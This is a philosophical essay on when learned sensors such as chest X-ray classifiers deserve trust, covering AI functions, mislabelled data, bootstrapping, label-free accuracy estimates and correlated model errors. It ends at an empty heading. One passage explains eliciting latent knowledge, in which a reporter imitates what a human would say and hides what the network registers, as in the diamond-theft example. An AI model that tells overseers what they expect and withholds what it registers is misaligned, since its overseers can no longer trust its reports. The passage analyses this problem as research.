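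Many AI systems have functions other than representing the world. Google DeepMind built AlphaCode to produce useful computer code, and YouTube's recommender system chooses videos that will keep people watching, even if that means recommending conspiracy theories. Carter argues that such systems pose a dilemma for Simion and Kelp's account. If functions of every kind count, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only representational functions count, the account cannot distinguish AlphaCode from the recommender, because neither has a representational function.

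Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that their account is primarily about trustworthiness to do some particular thing. The recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They also judge trustworthiness in a role by the role rather than by morality, so being disposed to carry out the boss's orders to kill counts towards being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms apply to the people who use the recommender and may give them a reason to modify it or stop using it.

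This answers Carter, but it also makes the account less useful to someone deciding whether to believe an output. A company could adjust a heart-rhythm app until it produces just enough alerts to make customers renew their subscriptions. The app could do this perfectly, and so be trustworthy in Kelp and Simion's sense, while most of its alerts were false. Customers see only the words "irregular rhythm detected", and they would see the same words if the company had trained the app for accuracy.

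It also matters which selection process gives a system its function. Training selects among the possible settings of one network, and the market selects among finished products. Carter uses both when he describes the diagnostic program, which engineers train for accuracy and people keep using because it is accurate. But even if engineers trained a program for accuracy, a hospital may keep it because it shortens the queue, whether or not it is accurate. Simion and Kelp's selected functions depend on why a type of product survives, so on their account the hospital's reasons would help determine the program's function.

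Others in this debate have proposed different sources for the obligations. According to Kelp and Simion, Rune Nyrup derives them from the norms that ought to govern the social practices in which a system takes part. Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced people in factories without becoming subject to moral norms. Nyrup's idea still fits the diagnostic program fairly well. A program that takes over part of a radiologist's work joins a practice in which missing a common tumour is a mistake, whatever its designer intended. Fei Song proposes instead that people trust the whole network of humans and machines, provided that the humans have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it works as it should.

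In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questions whether functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman and gives her a mind devoted to navigating vehicles, a skill that also keeps her alive. She has no obligation to navigate, so it is hard to see why a satellite navigation system would have one. Kelp and Simion reply that a thing with a function ought to fulfil it only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody installs in a car breaches no obligation. Their reply explains what the obligation would require but not where it comes from, which was Choi's question. A theory of trust in sensors needs a standard by which an output is right or wrong and some reason to expect most outputs to meet it, but it doesn't need obligations.

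### Parts that nobody designed

Intentions can supply such a standard more easily for a whole product than for its parts. The engineer who designed a washing machine can say what each valve is for, but the engineers who trained a classifier usually can't say what a particular unit in the middle of the network does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports Hurshman's 2024 argument that the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

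This matters to users because an output can be right for the wrong reason. Burge denies warrant to a true belief that results from a malfunction. If some state inside a classifier has the function of indicating fluid around the lungs, that state can malfunction even when the score is correct, and engineers can look for the fault. If nothing inside the network has a function, engineers can say that it produced a correct score in an unexpected way, but not that any part of it malfunctioned.

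Some philosophers, including Butlin, suggest that training might give a network's internal states their functions. They draw on theories of animal minds in which activity in a frog's brain has the function of carrying information about flies if doing so helped the frog's ancestors reproduce. Similarly, if an internal state of a network persisted through training because it responded to fluid and this lowered the penalty, its function might be to indicate fluid.

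Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models. They argue that an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection has given it a function involving that thing. Information alone isn't enough, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire, whereas neurons that evolved to detect edges do misrepresent when they fire and there is no edge.

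Language models are a difficult case because their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next piece of text. This gives them a function concerning words, and performing it well doesn't depend directly on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a better candidate in a later stage of training. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that the second model predicts high rankings for its answers. After this training, the model fails to perform one of its functions when its answer doesn't match the facts. It can have this function even if it often fails, just as prey animals can have the function of detecting predators even though they frequently mistake harmless things for them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a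 connection with things in the world is what matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Carter reaches the opposite conclusion about the ChatGPT of early 2023. He says its developers had optimised it for conversational fluency, so fluency took priority over accuracy when the two conflicted, and it therefore had no representational function. The disagreement is partly about what the people ranking the answers rewarded. Even conscientious raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, training pushes the model towards their mistakes.

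### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that people's present purposes matter more than a system's past. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its engineers trained it only to predict text.

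The proposal also offers an answer to Hurshman. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the function of the whole system, whether or not anyone knows about it. The abstract compares this with Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans had no conception of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of forming them. Likewise, if a unit in a classifier helps to detect fluid by responding to the fluid's curved upper edge, then responding to that edge is its function.

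Deployment functions and selected functions both allow a component to malfunction or misrepresent something. The abstract's argument for preferring deployment functions is that they fit the work of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks. These researchers generally want to explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now, which may differ from what training rewarded, so that they can predict and correct its failures.

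A sensor's deployment function seems the right standard for deciding what counts as an error. It is much less helpful in deciding whether to believe the outputs, because a deployment function is easy to acquire. An employer who uses a chest X-ray classifier to guess which applicants will be lazy has given it the function of identifying lazy people. On Graham's theory, a thing has a function only if it has performed it in the past, so there is at least some connection between having a function and being good at it. Deployment creates no such connection, so a nurse who knows what her software is for still needs to find out whether it works.

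The definition also doesn't settle what a sensor's function is when designers, deployers and users disagree about it. A developer may intend a program to rank X-rays by how soon a radiologist should read them. A hospital may buy it to replace the radiologist, and a nurse may use it to reassure herself about a diagnosis she has already made. If the program gives a sick patient a low score and the radiologist reads the image an hour late as a result, the developer may consider the delay tolerable. A hospital that has replaced its radiologist would send the same patient home because of that score.

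### When the labels leave something out

A made-up example shows how much can depend on the choice. Engineers have 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show a lesion. In 50 of these 300, the only lesion lies behind the heart. The people who labelled the images always miss lesions there, so they labelled all 50 "no lesion". The other 950 labels are correct.

Now compare two networks. Network A reproduces every label, while Network B finds every lesion.

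| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Agreement with the patients' lungs | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Lesions found | 250 of 300 (83%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Reports of "no lesion" that are right | 700 of 750 (93%) | 700 of 700 (100%) |

Training would favour the worse network. For the chest X-ray classifier, the penalty for giving a hidden lesion a probability of 0.95 is about 3.0, because the label is 0, while the penalty for giving it a probability of 0.05 is only about 0.05. If the engineers started with Network B and continued training, they would gradually turn it into Network A. Testing on held-out images wouldn't expose the problem if the same people had labelled those images too. Network A would get a perfect score, and Network B would appear to raise 50 false alarms.

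If function comes from the developers' intentions, Network A makes 50 errors, since the developers wanted it to find lesions, not to copy their labellers. A clinic that uses it to find lesions would also count 50 errors. Market selection gives no clear answer. If nobody traces later illness back to the missed lesions, clinics may keep buying the product, and it will survive because of the lesions it does find and perhaps its price.

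An account based on training has the most trouble. The training history fits "detect what the labellers call a lesion" better than "detect lesions", although one could say that training selected the network's internal states for detecting lesions, since that is how they lowered the penalty in most of the images. Jerry Fodor raised a similar complaint about frogs, which Cappelen and Dever recount. A frog's brain might represent flies, or merely small, dark, flying things, and if all such things in its pond are flies, its evolutionary history can't determine which. In the X-ray collection, the two descriptions of the network's function give different answers for 50 images, and in all of them training penalised the network for finding the lesion. Similarly, if frogs had gone hungry whenever they caught one particular species of fly, hardly anybody would say that their visual system had the function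 of detecting that species.

So training can't be the only source of a learned sensor's function, unless we accept that Network A is working perfectly when it misses a lesion behind the heart. Deployment functions let us correctly say that the network as a whole is failing, but they don't let us identify a faulty part. No component of Network A helps find lesions behind the heart, so none has that function. This is acceptable because the error was in the labelling.

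Cappelen and Dever consider avoiding the question of function by treating an output simply as evidence, without asking what it means. They object with the example of a stop-sign detector. Its training establishes that it responds to some complicated property of photographs that went together with stop signs in the training set. They conclude that there is no good reason to expect the connection to hold in new photographs. This conclusion is too strong, because success on photographs held out of training is some reason to expect it.

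The suggestion works well when the right figures are available. A nurse who knows that 93% of Network A's negative reports are right about the patients' lungs can use those reports as evidence without any view about the network's function. But calculating that figure from the labels would give 100%, so the nurse would need the results of another test to get the right one.

### Reporting what is so or what a labeller would say

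A network might carry information that its outputs don't reveal. Suppose engineers train a large network to predict how patients' chests will look on a scan a year later. To do this well, it may need an internal state that responds to lesions behind the heart, since these will grow. The engineers then train a second program, a reporter, to read the network's internal states and answer "Is there a lesion?"

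The engineers can train the reporter only on images for which they think they know the answer. The resulting reporter might answer according to the state that responds to lesions, or it might answer as a human labeller would after looking at the image. If all the labels were correct, both kinds of reporter would do equally well in training, and nobody could tell from the scores which one the engineers had produced. The two would differ only on images that would fool a labeller, which are the images a clinic most needs help with.

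Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so a person watching the video would say the diamond was still there. A network that predicts what the camera will show might still have internal states that reflect the theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called a reporter that conveys this information a direct translator, and one that gives the answer the person would give a human simulator.

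Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways of training a reporter and tried to describe a situation in which each would fail. For instance, engineers might prefer the simplest reporter that fits the data. This works if translating the network's states is simpler than imitating a person, but translation could just as well be more complicated, particularly if the network represents the world very differently from a human.

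In the X-ray example, the labels are wrong about the 50 hidden lesions, so a reporter that gives the true answer scores 95% and one that imitates the labellers scores 100%. Ordinary training would therefore select the imitator. The imitator fails at the function the clinic intends for the reporter, but knowing the intended function doesn't give the clinic a way to find out whether it has bought an imitator.

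This problem doesn't arise in the same form for human vision, because animals learn from their surroundings directly, without a labeller. A mouse that overlooks a hawk is in danger whatever other mice believe about hawks. People learn some visual categories from one another, and medical students can pick up their teachers' blind spots, but people learn to see shapes and distances largely by interacting with objects.

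### General-purpose models as sensors

A nurse with no specialised software might upload an X-ray to a general-purpose chatbot and ask whether the patient has tuberculosis. The chatbot's developers may never have trained it for this task or even thought about it. On the deployment account, the nurse's use of the chatbot is enough to give it the function of detecting tuberculosis. If the company that runs the chatbot has told customers not to use it for diagnosis, the nurse's purpose conflicts with the company's.

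Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the request itself could do part of what training does. Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their adjustable numbers. They describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large model, some colour words with the numerical codes that screens use for those colours. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colour words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is a real form of learning and can give a model a function that concerns the world, though only until it has finished responding. A nurse who supplied several X-rays with confirmed diagnoses might give a model such a temporary function.

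They are more cautious about requests without examples. Such requests may create a standard of success in a few domains, such as games, where the rules settle what is right. But unlike the rules of a game, the state of a patient's lungs isn't in the text. A hidden instruction to be truthful, which some commercial chatbots receive, might help supply the standard, but it wouldn't provide any practice at reading X-rays.

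Because its function began a minute ago, the chatbot also has no past successes at this task to define normal conditions. Swampman is in a similar position in his first minute, but unlike the chatbot, he soon bumps into trees and learns from it. General-purpose models may still read X-rays accurately, and a hospital can test whether they do. If the test goes well, its results will give the staff a good reason to trust the model, but the comparison with natural vision will add nothing to that reason.

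### How far the comparison with eyesight goes

The comparison between natural selection and training is more useful for a specialised sensor. Both keep what works without anyone having to understand the result, and both produce systems whose parts may have functions their owners don't know about, as with the minerals in Roman concrete. A classifier, like an eye, can also be working perfectly and still produce a false result because the circumstances are unusual.

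But evolution and training differ in length and in what they select for. Evolution shaped animal vision over many generations, in bodies that had to find food and avoid being eaten. Engineers train a classifier on a fixed collection of images to match recorded answers. Natural selection can favour false alarms, as with the rabbit that bolts at every shadow, while training penalises them directly. Training may therefore select for accuracy more directly than evolution did if the recorded answers are correct, but it also rewards the classifier for reproducing any errors in them, as with the hidden lesions.

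Normal conditions are also harder to identify for a classifier than for a human eye. Human eyes have a long shared history, and most people live in surroundings fairly similar to those in which vision evolved. For a classifier, normal conditions might be those at the hospital where the training images were taken, those listed in the developer's instructions, or those at the clinic that now uses it. The answer depends on which source of function one accepts. A developer can therefore defend a product that performs badly in a screening van by saying that it was never meant for vans, while the clinic that sent it there says that it has failed. People have to measure how much accuracy the classifier loses in such a move.

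Action and the other senses help eyesight a great deal. A woman who misjudges the height of a step stumbles and looks more carefully at the next one. If she isn't sure whether a grape is plastic, she can squeeze it. A typical classifier processes an image once and can't obtain another. When the laboratory later finds bacteria, the software stays the same unless somebody collects such results and retrains it.

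Some devices do correct themselves to a degree. The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* points out that a device's compensating mechanisms imply a standard of correctness, even if nobody has stated one, because they work to keep the device directed at the same thing. An X-ray program that adjusts for exposure before giving a score has such a mechanism, but it compensates only for a disturbance its engineers foresaw. A robot that compares its camera with its touch sensors as it picks things up is much closer to an animal in this respect.

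Finally, a new user can change a sensor's purpose overnight, which nobody can do to a pair of eyes. For example, a clinic might use software to decide which patients to test first, until a new manager uses the same software to decide which patients to send home. A low score used to mean a later test and now means being sent home, and the evidence that supported the old use may not support the new one.

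A purpose can also change without the user's knowledge. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank whose program predicts which borrowers will fail to repay their loans. The engineers later realise that some mistakes cost much more than others and retrain the program to reduce the money lost. It may now be wrong about default more often, because it has become better at detecting costly defaults and gives less weight to small ones. Whether it has become less accurate depends on what it is for. A loan officer who doesn't know about the change will still read "yes" as "this person will default".

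The same could happen to a nurse if a developer retrained its software to find only lesions that need treatment but didn't change the words on the screen. An announcement that the new version is more accurate wouldn't alert the nurse to the change. The clinic would have to ask which recorded answers the developer used to measure the improvement.

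## Whether a sensor can be shown reliable without an independent check

Recorded answers cost money, so a clinic may be tempted to judge its software by the software's own outputs. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and their standard example is a fuel gauge.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In an example from Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has never found out whether it works. One morning she sees that it reads "F" and, because she trusts it, believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge matches the tank. The next day the needle is lower, and she again concludes that they match. After many days without a mismatch, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

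The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains how Vogel used Roxanne's case against reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. Roxanne's gauge happens to be excellent, so her beliefs about the tank come from a reliable process, as do her beliefs about the dial. Combining beliefs and generalising from many cases are also reliable methods. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in believing the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank.

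Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem arises even without generalising. If Roxanne knew from the start that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single "match" would settle the question in the gauge's favour.

Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable and M the event that Roxanne notes a match:

P(R | M) = P(M | R) × P(R) / [P(M | R) × P(R) + P(M | not R) × P(not R)]

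Her procedure produces a match whether or not the gauge works, so P(M | R) and P(M | not R) are both 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(R). If she was 50% confident at the start that the gauge works, she should still be 50% confident after a thousand matches.

An operator can test whether a gauge works by comparing its readings with a dipstick. Suppose a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one 25% of the time. If she starts out 50% confident that the gauge works, one agreement raises her confidence to 79%, and three raise it to 98%. If the first comparison is a disagreement, her confidence falls to 6%.

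Titelbaum calls procedures like Roxanne's no-lose investigations. The investigator starts without justification for some claim. She knows that nothing she is about to do could count against it, and that if it is true she will gain justification for it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would not allow this, except in some odd cases involving memory loss. He imagines a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester is a ladies' man and every story is true, but the king would have heard equally good stories either way, so he hasn't learned whether the jester is one.

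A hospital can accidentally check diagnostic software against the software's own output. If staff enter the software's report in the patient's record as the diagnosis, an auditor who later compares the two will find perfect agreement. A more common mistake is to let a radiologist see the software's score before she writes the report that will serve as ground truth. The comparison still provides some evidence, because she may disagree with the software. But she will sometimes defer to it when it is wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

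### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many theories besides reliabilism have this problem. In his example, a father tells his son that a table in a shop is red. The boy asks whether it might be a white table under a red light. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it can't be a white table under a red light. The complaint is that the father can't properly find out in this way that there is no red light. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* stresses that his logic may still be valid.

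Cohen attributes the problem to theories that reject a principle he calls KR, under which a source, such as a gauge, can give someone knowledge only if she knows that it is reliable. Any theory without this rule lets her gain knowledge from the gauge first and then use that knowledge to conclude that the gauge is reliable. The rule must also require her to know beforehand that the gauge is reliable. Otherwise she could gain both pieces of knowledge at once, since the belief that the gauge is reliable fits everything the gauge has led her to believe.

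Under the stricter rule, a person must know that a source is reliable before she can learn anything from it. She would need a second source to check the first, and she would first have to know that the second was reliable too. Because she has only so many sources, she would end up reasoning in a circle or knowing nothing. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and many philosophers would rather allow some easy knowledge, in which a person uses a source's own outputs to establish its reliability, than accept that conclusion.

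Burge also rejects the rule, since he holds that a child can have warrant for believing what she sees without any view about her eyes. But he denies that this commits him to accepting bootstrapping, because he thinks such reasoning is bad wherever its premises come from. Suppose a woman believes, after reading the census figures, that Istanbul has more people than Vienna. She notes that she believes this and that it is true, and counts one correct belief. She could do the same for thousands of her beliefs without finding a mistake. Her list would not be evidence that she is reliable, even though each belief rests on good reasons and not on an entitlement, because she has checked each belief only against itself. Burge says that people have to compare their beliefs with independent indications of the truth to get evidence of reliability.

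This seems a good answer to the charge that entitlement is to blame, but a reliabilist still has to explain why a chain of reliable steps doesn't justify its conclusion. Burge's explanation is that the premises were not independent, so the generalisation was not a good one. That covers the ordinary version of Roxanne's reasoning but not Titelbaum's version, which involves no generalisation.

Burge accepts one short argument for concluding that a belief was reliably produced. If a woman has warrant for believing that a ball is red, and only reliable processes give warrant, she may conclude that a reliable process produced her belief. He doesn't offer this as evidence that would settle a doubt. A person with defective eyes could reason the same way, reach a false conclusion and notice nothing wrong.

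He also mentions a small exception to his verdict on bootstrapping. The visual system can detect that a colour looks unstable or that the lighting is strange, and a belief may then fail to form. For someone whose eyes are already reliable, a long run without such warnings might be slight additional evidence of that reliability. X-ray software that rejects blurred images gives its users similar evidence that the images it accepts are sharp, but no evidence that it can recognise tuberculosis.

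### White's argument from probability

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, attacks default warrant more directly. His target is Pryor's dogmatism, the view that a perceptual experience is enough to justify a belief unless there is a reason for doubt. White argues that how things look to a person can justify her belief only if she has independent justification for ruling out illusions that would look the same.

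*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* sets up a version with numbers. Before anyone looks, a table is equally likely to be red or white, and white light is twice as likely as red light. Suppose the table will look red in every combination except a white table in white light. Once it looks red, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Possibility | Before looking | After the table looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red table, white light | 1/3 | 1/2 |
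| Red table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| White table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| White table, white light | 1/3 | 0 |

When the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4, as it should. But the probability that it is a white table under a red light, as the boy suspects, also rises, from 1/6 to 1/4. The father was therefore using the table's appearance as evidence against a possibility that it makes more likely. He also can't become more confident that the table is red than he already was that there would be no such trick. White concludes that confidence that there is no trick must come from something other than the experience.

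The effect is large in the screening van, where tuberculosis is rare. Before the X-ray, a person there has a 9.9% chance of being healthy and getting flagged. Once she is flagged, the chance that the flag is a false alarm rises to about 92%. A nurse who concluded from the flag that the person had tuberculosis, and therefore that the flag was not a false alarm, would usually be wrong.

Burge replies that the argument conflates two probabilities. The first is the probability that a mistaken belief of some type will occur, which rises when a belief of that type occurs because there is now a belief that could be mistaken. The second is the probability that a belief of that type is mistaken if it occurs, which its occurrence doesn't change. In the van, this second probability was 92% both before and after the flag appeared. For ordinary sight in ordinary conditions it is very low, and it stays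 low when the woman sees a hand. Her belief that *this* is a hand is also about the particular thing she is looking at, so she would usually have had no earlier level of confidence in it that could rise or fall.

According to Burge, the visual system stores something like the second probability for each type of perception. Evolution set most of these values, and feedback during a person's life adjusts them. The system relies more on its estimates of near distances than of far ones. When sight and touch conflict, people weight each roughly according to its accuracy. Warrant depends on how well the stored values match the real rates of success, and the perceiver doesn't need to know that the values exist.

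Burge agrees with White that an experience by itself gives no warrant, and that the support has to be in place before the experience happens. He denies only that the support has to be a belief or a reason. White could say that a woman who can't cite any of this support shouldn't be confident, and Burge would answer that White is again asking too much of children.

A learned sensor's output can't establish how often outputs of its type are wrong, so something else must. For eyesight, long feedback from the world did this. For software, somebody has to compare outputs with right answers in the place where the software is used. Suppose a nurse learned how far to trust a flag at a clinic where 31% of flags were false alarms. If she then uses the software in a van, where the rate is different, she will trust its flags too much or too little.

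### Why eyesight gets an exemption

It may seem unfair to demand an independent check of software when nobody can supply one for their own eyes. Reading an eye chart takes eyesight, and Alston (1986) argues in *Epistemic Circularity* that more elaborate checks have the same problem. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A camera could confirm it, but somebody has to look at the photographs. If a second instrument reads the photographs, somebody has to look at its display. Even if ecology were advanced enough to predict the goldfinch, it would still rest on observations. The argument that the senses must be reliable because predictions based on them come true also rests on observations, since people find out whether a prediction came true by looking.

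Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out every alternative.

Alston holds that an argument for a source's reliability can justify its conclusion even when the premises come from that same source. For example, someone might check a large sample of perceptual beliefs by looking again and find that 97% are true. If seeing justifies beliefs without any prior justification for trusting the eyes, then her premises are justified, and she can draw a justified conclusion from them. But the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the senses, because that person will also doubt the premises. In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston admits that if gazing into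 a crystal ball is reliable, its own record can also be used to show that it is. People want to know which sources deserve trust, and they can't find out from this kind of argument.

By Alston's definition, a chest X-ray classifier isn't basic, because a laboratory can test its scores without using it. Even someone who doubted the classifier completely could make sense of the results. It is therefore reasonable to apply Cohen's strict rule to devices while exempting eyesight. The rule is hard to satisfy because it leads to a regress, but for devices the regress stops quickly, since the chain of checks ends in sources that people can't do without anyway.

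The difference matters most when there is a reason for doubt. If a nurse hears that the software does badly on images from portable machines, she has a reason to doubt its reports on those images. More reports from the same software can't remove that reason, however consistent they are, but a few dozen laboratory results might.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

To avoid the cost of independent checks, engineers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, meaning images for which nobody has the right answers. They especially want to do this under distribution shift, when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was tested on.

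Without an independent check, no method can show that a sensor is reliable unless it makes assumptions. Suppose two clinics have identical sets of 1,000 X-rays, and the software flags the same 200 in each. At the first clinic, 180 of the flagged patients have active tuberculosis. At the second, only 90 do, and the rest have scars from old infections that look the same on an X-ray. A method that uses only the images and the software's scores gets identical inputs from both clinics, so it must give both the same estimate of how many flagged patients have active tuberculosis, and that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

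In 2022 Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a method that often works well in practice. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of the labelled images from the original hospital. The engineers find the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images, say 0.7. They then count how many unlabelled images from the new hospital have confidence above 0.7. If 80% do, they estimate the model's accuracy there at 80%. Garg and colleagues found these estimates considerably more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of standard image and text collections.

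Estimating a model's accuracy from its confidence assumes that the confidence falls when the accuracy does. A network that has learned to recognise a mark stamped on images from one hospital may be just as confident at a second hospital that stamps the same mark on everyone's images. If its estimated accuracy was 90% at the first hospital, the estimate would stay at 90% at the second, however many patients the network got wrong. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how new cases differ from old ones, determining a classifier's accuracy on the new cases is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for them. People can sometimes defend such an assumption, for instance when they know that only the mix of ages has changed. But they need outside knowledge to do so, and that knowledge partly serves as an independent check.

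### What agreement between models is worth

Another way to reduce checking is to run a second model and see whether the two agree. Suppose two classifiers are each right for 90% of patients. If their errors were independent, agreement would be an excellent check, because both would be right for 81% of patients and both wrong for 1%. They would agree on 82% of patients and be right in 98.8% of those cases.

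Suppose two classifiers learned from similar images and share most of their mistakes. Both are wrong about 8% of patients, and each is wrong alone about a further 2%. They agree on 96% of patients, but when they agree they are right only 91.7% of the time. They agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A clinic that knew only the 96% agreement rate might conclude that both classifiers were very accurate.

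Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that disagreement could nevertheless reveal a network's error rate. They trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random choices during training, and found that the two networks disagreed on about the same share of new images as each got wrong. They proved that this follows if a large group of such networks is calibrated, meaning that an answer chosen by 70% of the networks, for example, is right about 70% of the time. Andreas Kirsch and Yarin Gal objected that this calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most want the estimate. Checking whether it has got worse on new data requires labels. The classifiers in the example above all have error rates of 10%, but one pair disagrees on 18% of patients and the other on 4%, so neither pair's disagreement rate matches its error rate.

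Shared errors are common. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one widely used test, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. So a clinic can't assume that buying its second classifier from another supplier makes the second opinion independent.

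### Combining a few checks with many outputs

A small number of independent checks can make a large number of unchecked outputs useful. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a method for this in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a health ministry wants to know what share of a population has tuberculosis. It has software reports for N people, and for a further n people, whom it has chosen at random from the same population, it has both reports and laboratory results. Let f be the software's report and Y the laboratory result, each 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The estimate is:

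estimated share = (average of f over the N people) + (average of Y − f over the n people)

The first average is what the ministry would get by trusting the software. The second corrects it by the software's average error.

Suppose the software flags 16% of 10,000 people. Among 500 other people with laboratory results, it gives 15 false alarms and misses 5 cases, so the average of Y − f (laboratory result minus software result) is (5 − 15)/500, or −2%. Adding this to 16% gives an estimate of 14%. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 3.0 from the 500 laboratory results alone. Worse software would give a wider interval, but the interval would still be valid because the software's errors are measured against the laboratory results.

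The method certifies an average. In the example, the ministry learns that roughly 1,400 of the 10,000 people are ill, but not which ones. Of the 420 people whom the software left unflagged among the 500, five were ill, so about 100 of the 8,400 unflagged people in the large group probably are too. A nurse with one of them in front of her has a good estimate of how often reports like hers are wrong and no check of this one. (Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of possible answers to each output, gives guarantees of a similarly general kind.)

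Developers increasingly use one model to grade another and correct the grades with a small set of true labels. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if the grading model is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

The saving is often smaller. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, it equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For example, one of the two classifiers that are each right for about 90% of patients could grade the other by whether they agree. If their errors are independent, using the judge saves 39% of the laboratory tests. If they share most of their errors, as in the second case above, it saves about 7%. A judge that is much better than the model can save more, but the developers would then probably use the judge as the sensor.

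### How many checks are enough

If a clinic checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the unchecked outputs may still contain some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks will all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if more than 1% of outputs were wrong, the clinic would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one error. Statisticians say that the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n clean checks is 3/n.

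A lower bound on the error rate requires many more checks. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 checks without an error. One error in the first 300 checks would raise the earlier bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Random checks also reach mostly easy cases. Among 300 people chosen at random in the van, only about three have tuberculosis. Software that misses three in ten patients with the disease would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all three, so catching them would be weak evidence of its sensitivity. To include 300 people with the disease, the ministry would have to test about 30,000. It can save money by testing more of the people it already suspects are ill, as long as it records how it chose them and weights the results accordingly.

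Given these figures, a strict policy of independent checking seems less demanding for some uses than for others. A screening programme that can tolerate a 1% error rate can find out within a few weeks whether it meets that limit. A developer who claims that a sensor almost never fails needs either an enormous number of checks or an understanding of how the sensor works to support that claim.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

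Sometimes there is no better source to check a sensor against. Hasok Chang describes such a case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers marked the levels of a liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal parts. But this gives the right temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, and thermometers with different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one with alcohol read about 44 and one with water about 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, scientists needed to know the true temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer.

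Scientists developing the thermometer got out of this circle gradually. People first judged temperature by sensation. They accepted simple instruments because the readings rose and fell roughly as sensation suggested, and then used those instruments to correct sensation. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, and it is easier to believe the instrument than the hands. Scientists next looked for events that always happened at the same temperature. The boiling point of water was less steady than they had assumed, but they learned to control the conditions, partly by measuring the temperature of the steam instead of the water. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: each stage relies on the one before it and also corrects it.

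In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers against each other without assuming any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, which counted against mercury. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault varied the density of the air inside them.

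Regnault's test differs from Roxanne's because a thermometer could fail it, and mercury thermometers did. But all the thermometers of one type could pass and still share an error, just as two classifiers can agree and both be wrong. The test could rule out types of thermometer, but scientists gained a firmer reason to trust the air thermometer only later, when William Thomson's theory of absolute temperature let them calculate its error.

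### Reading a model's internal activity

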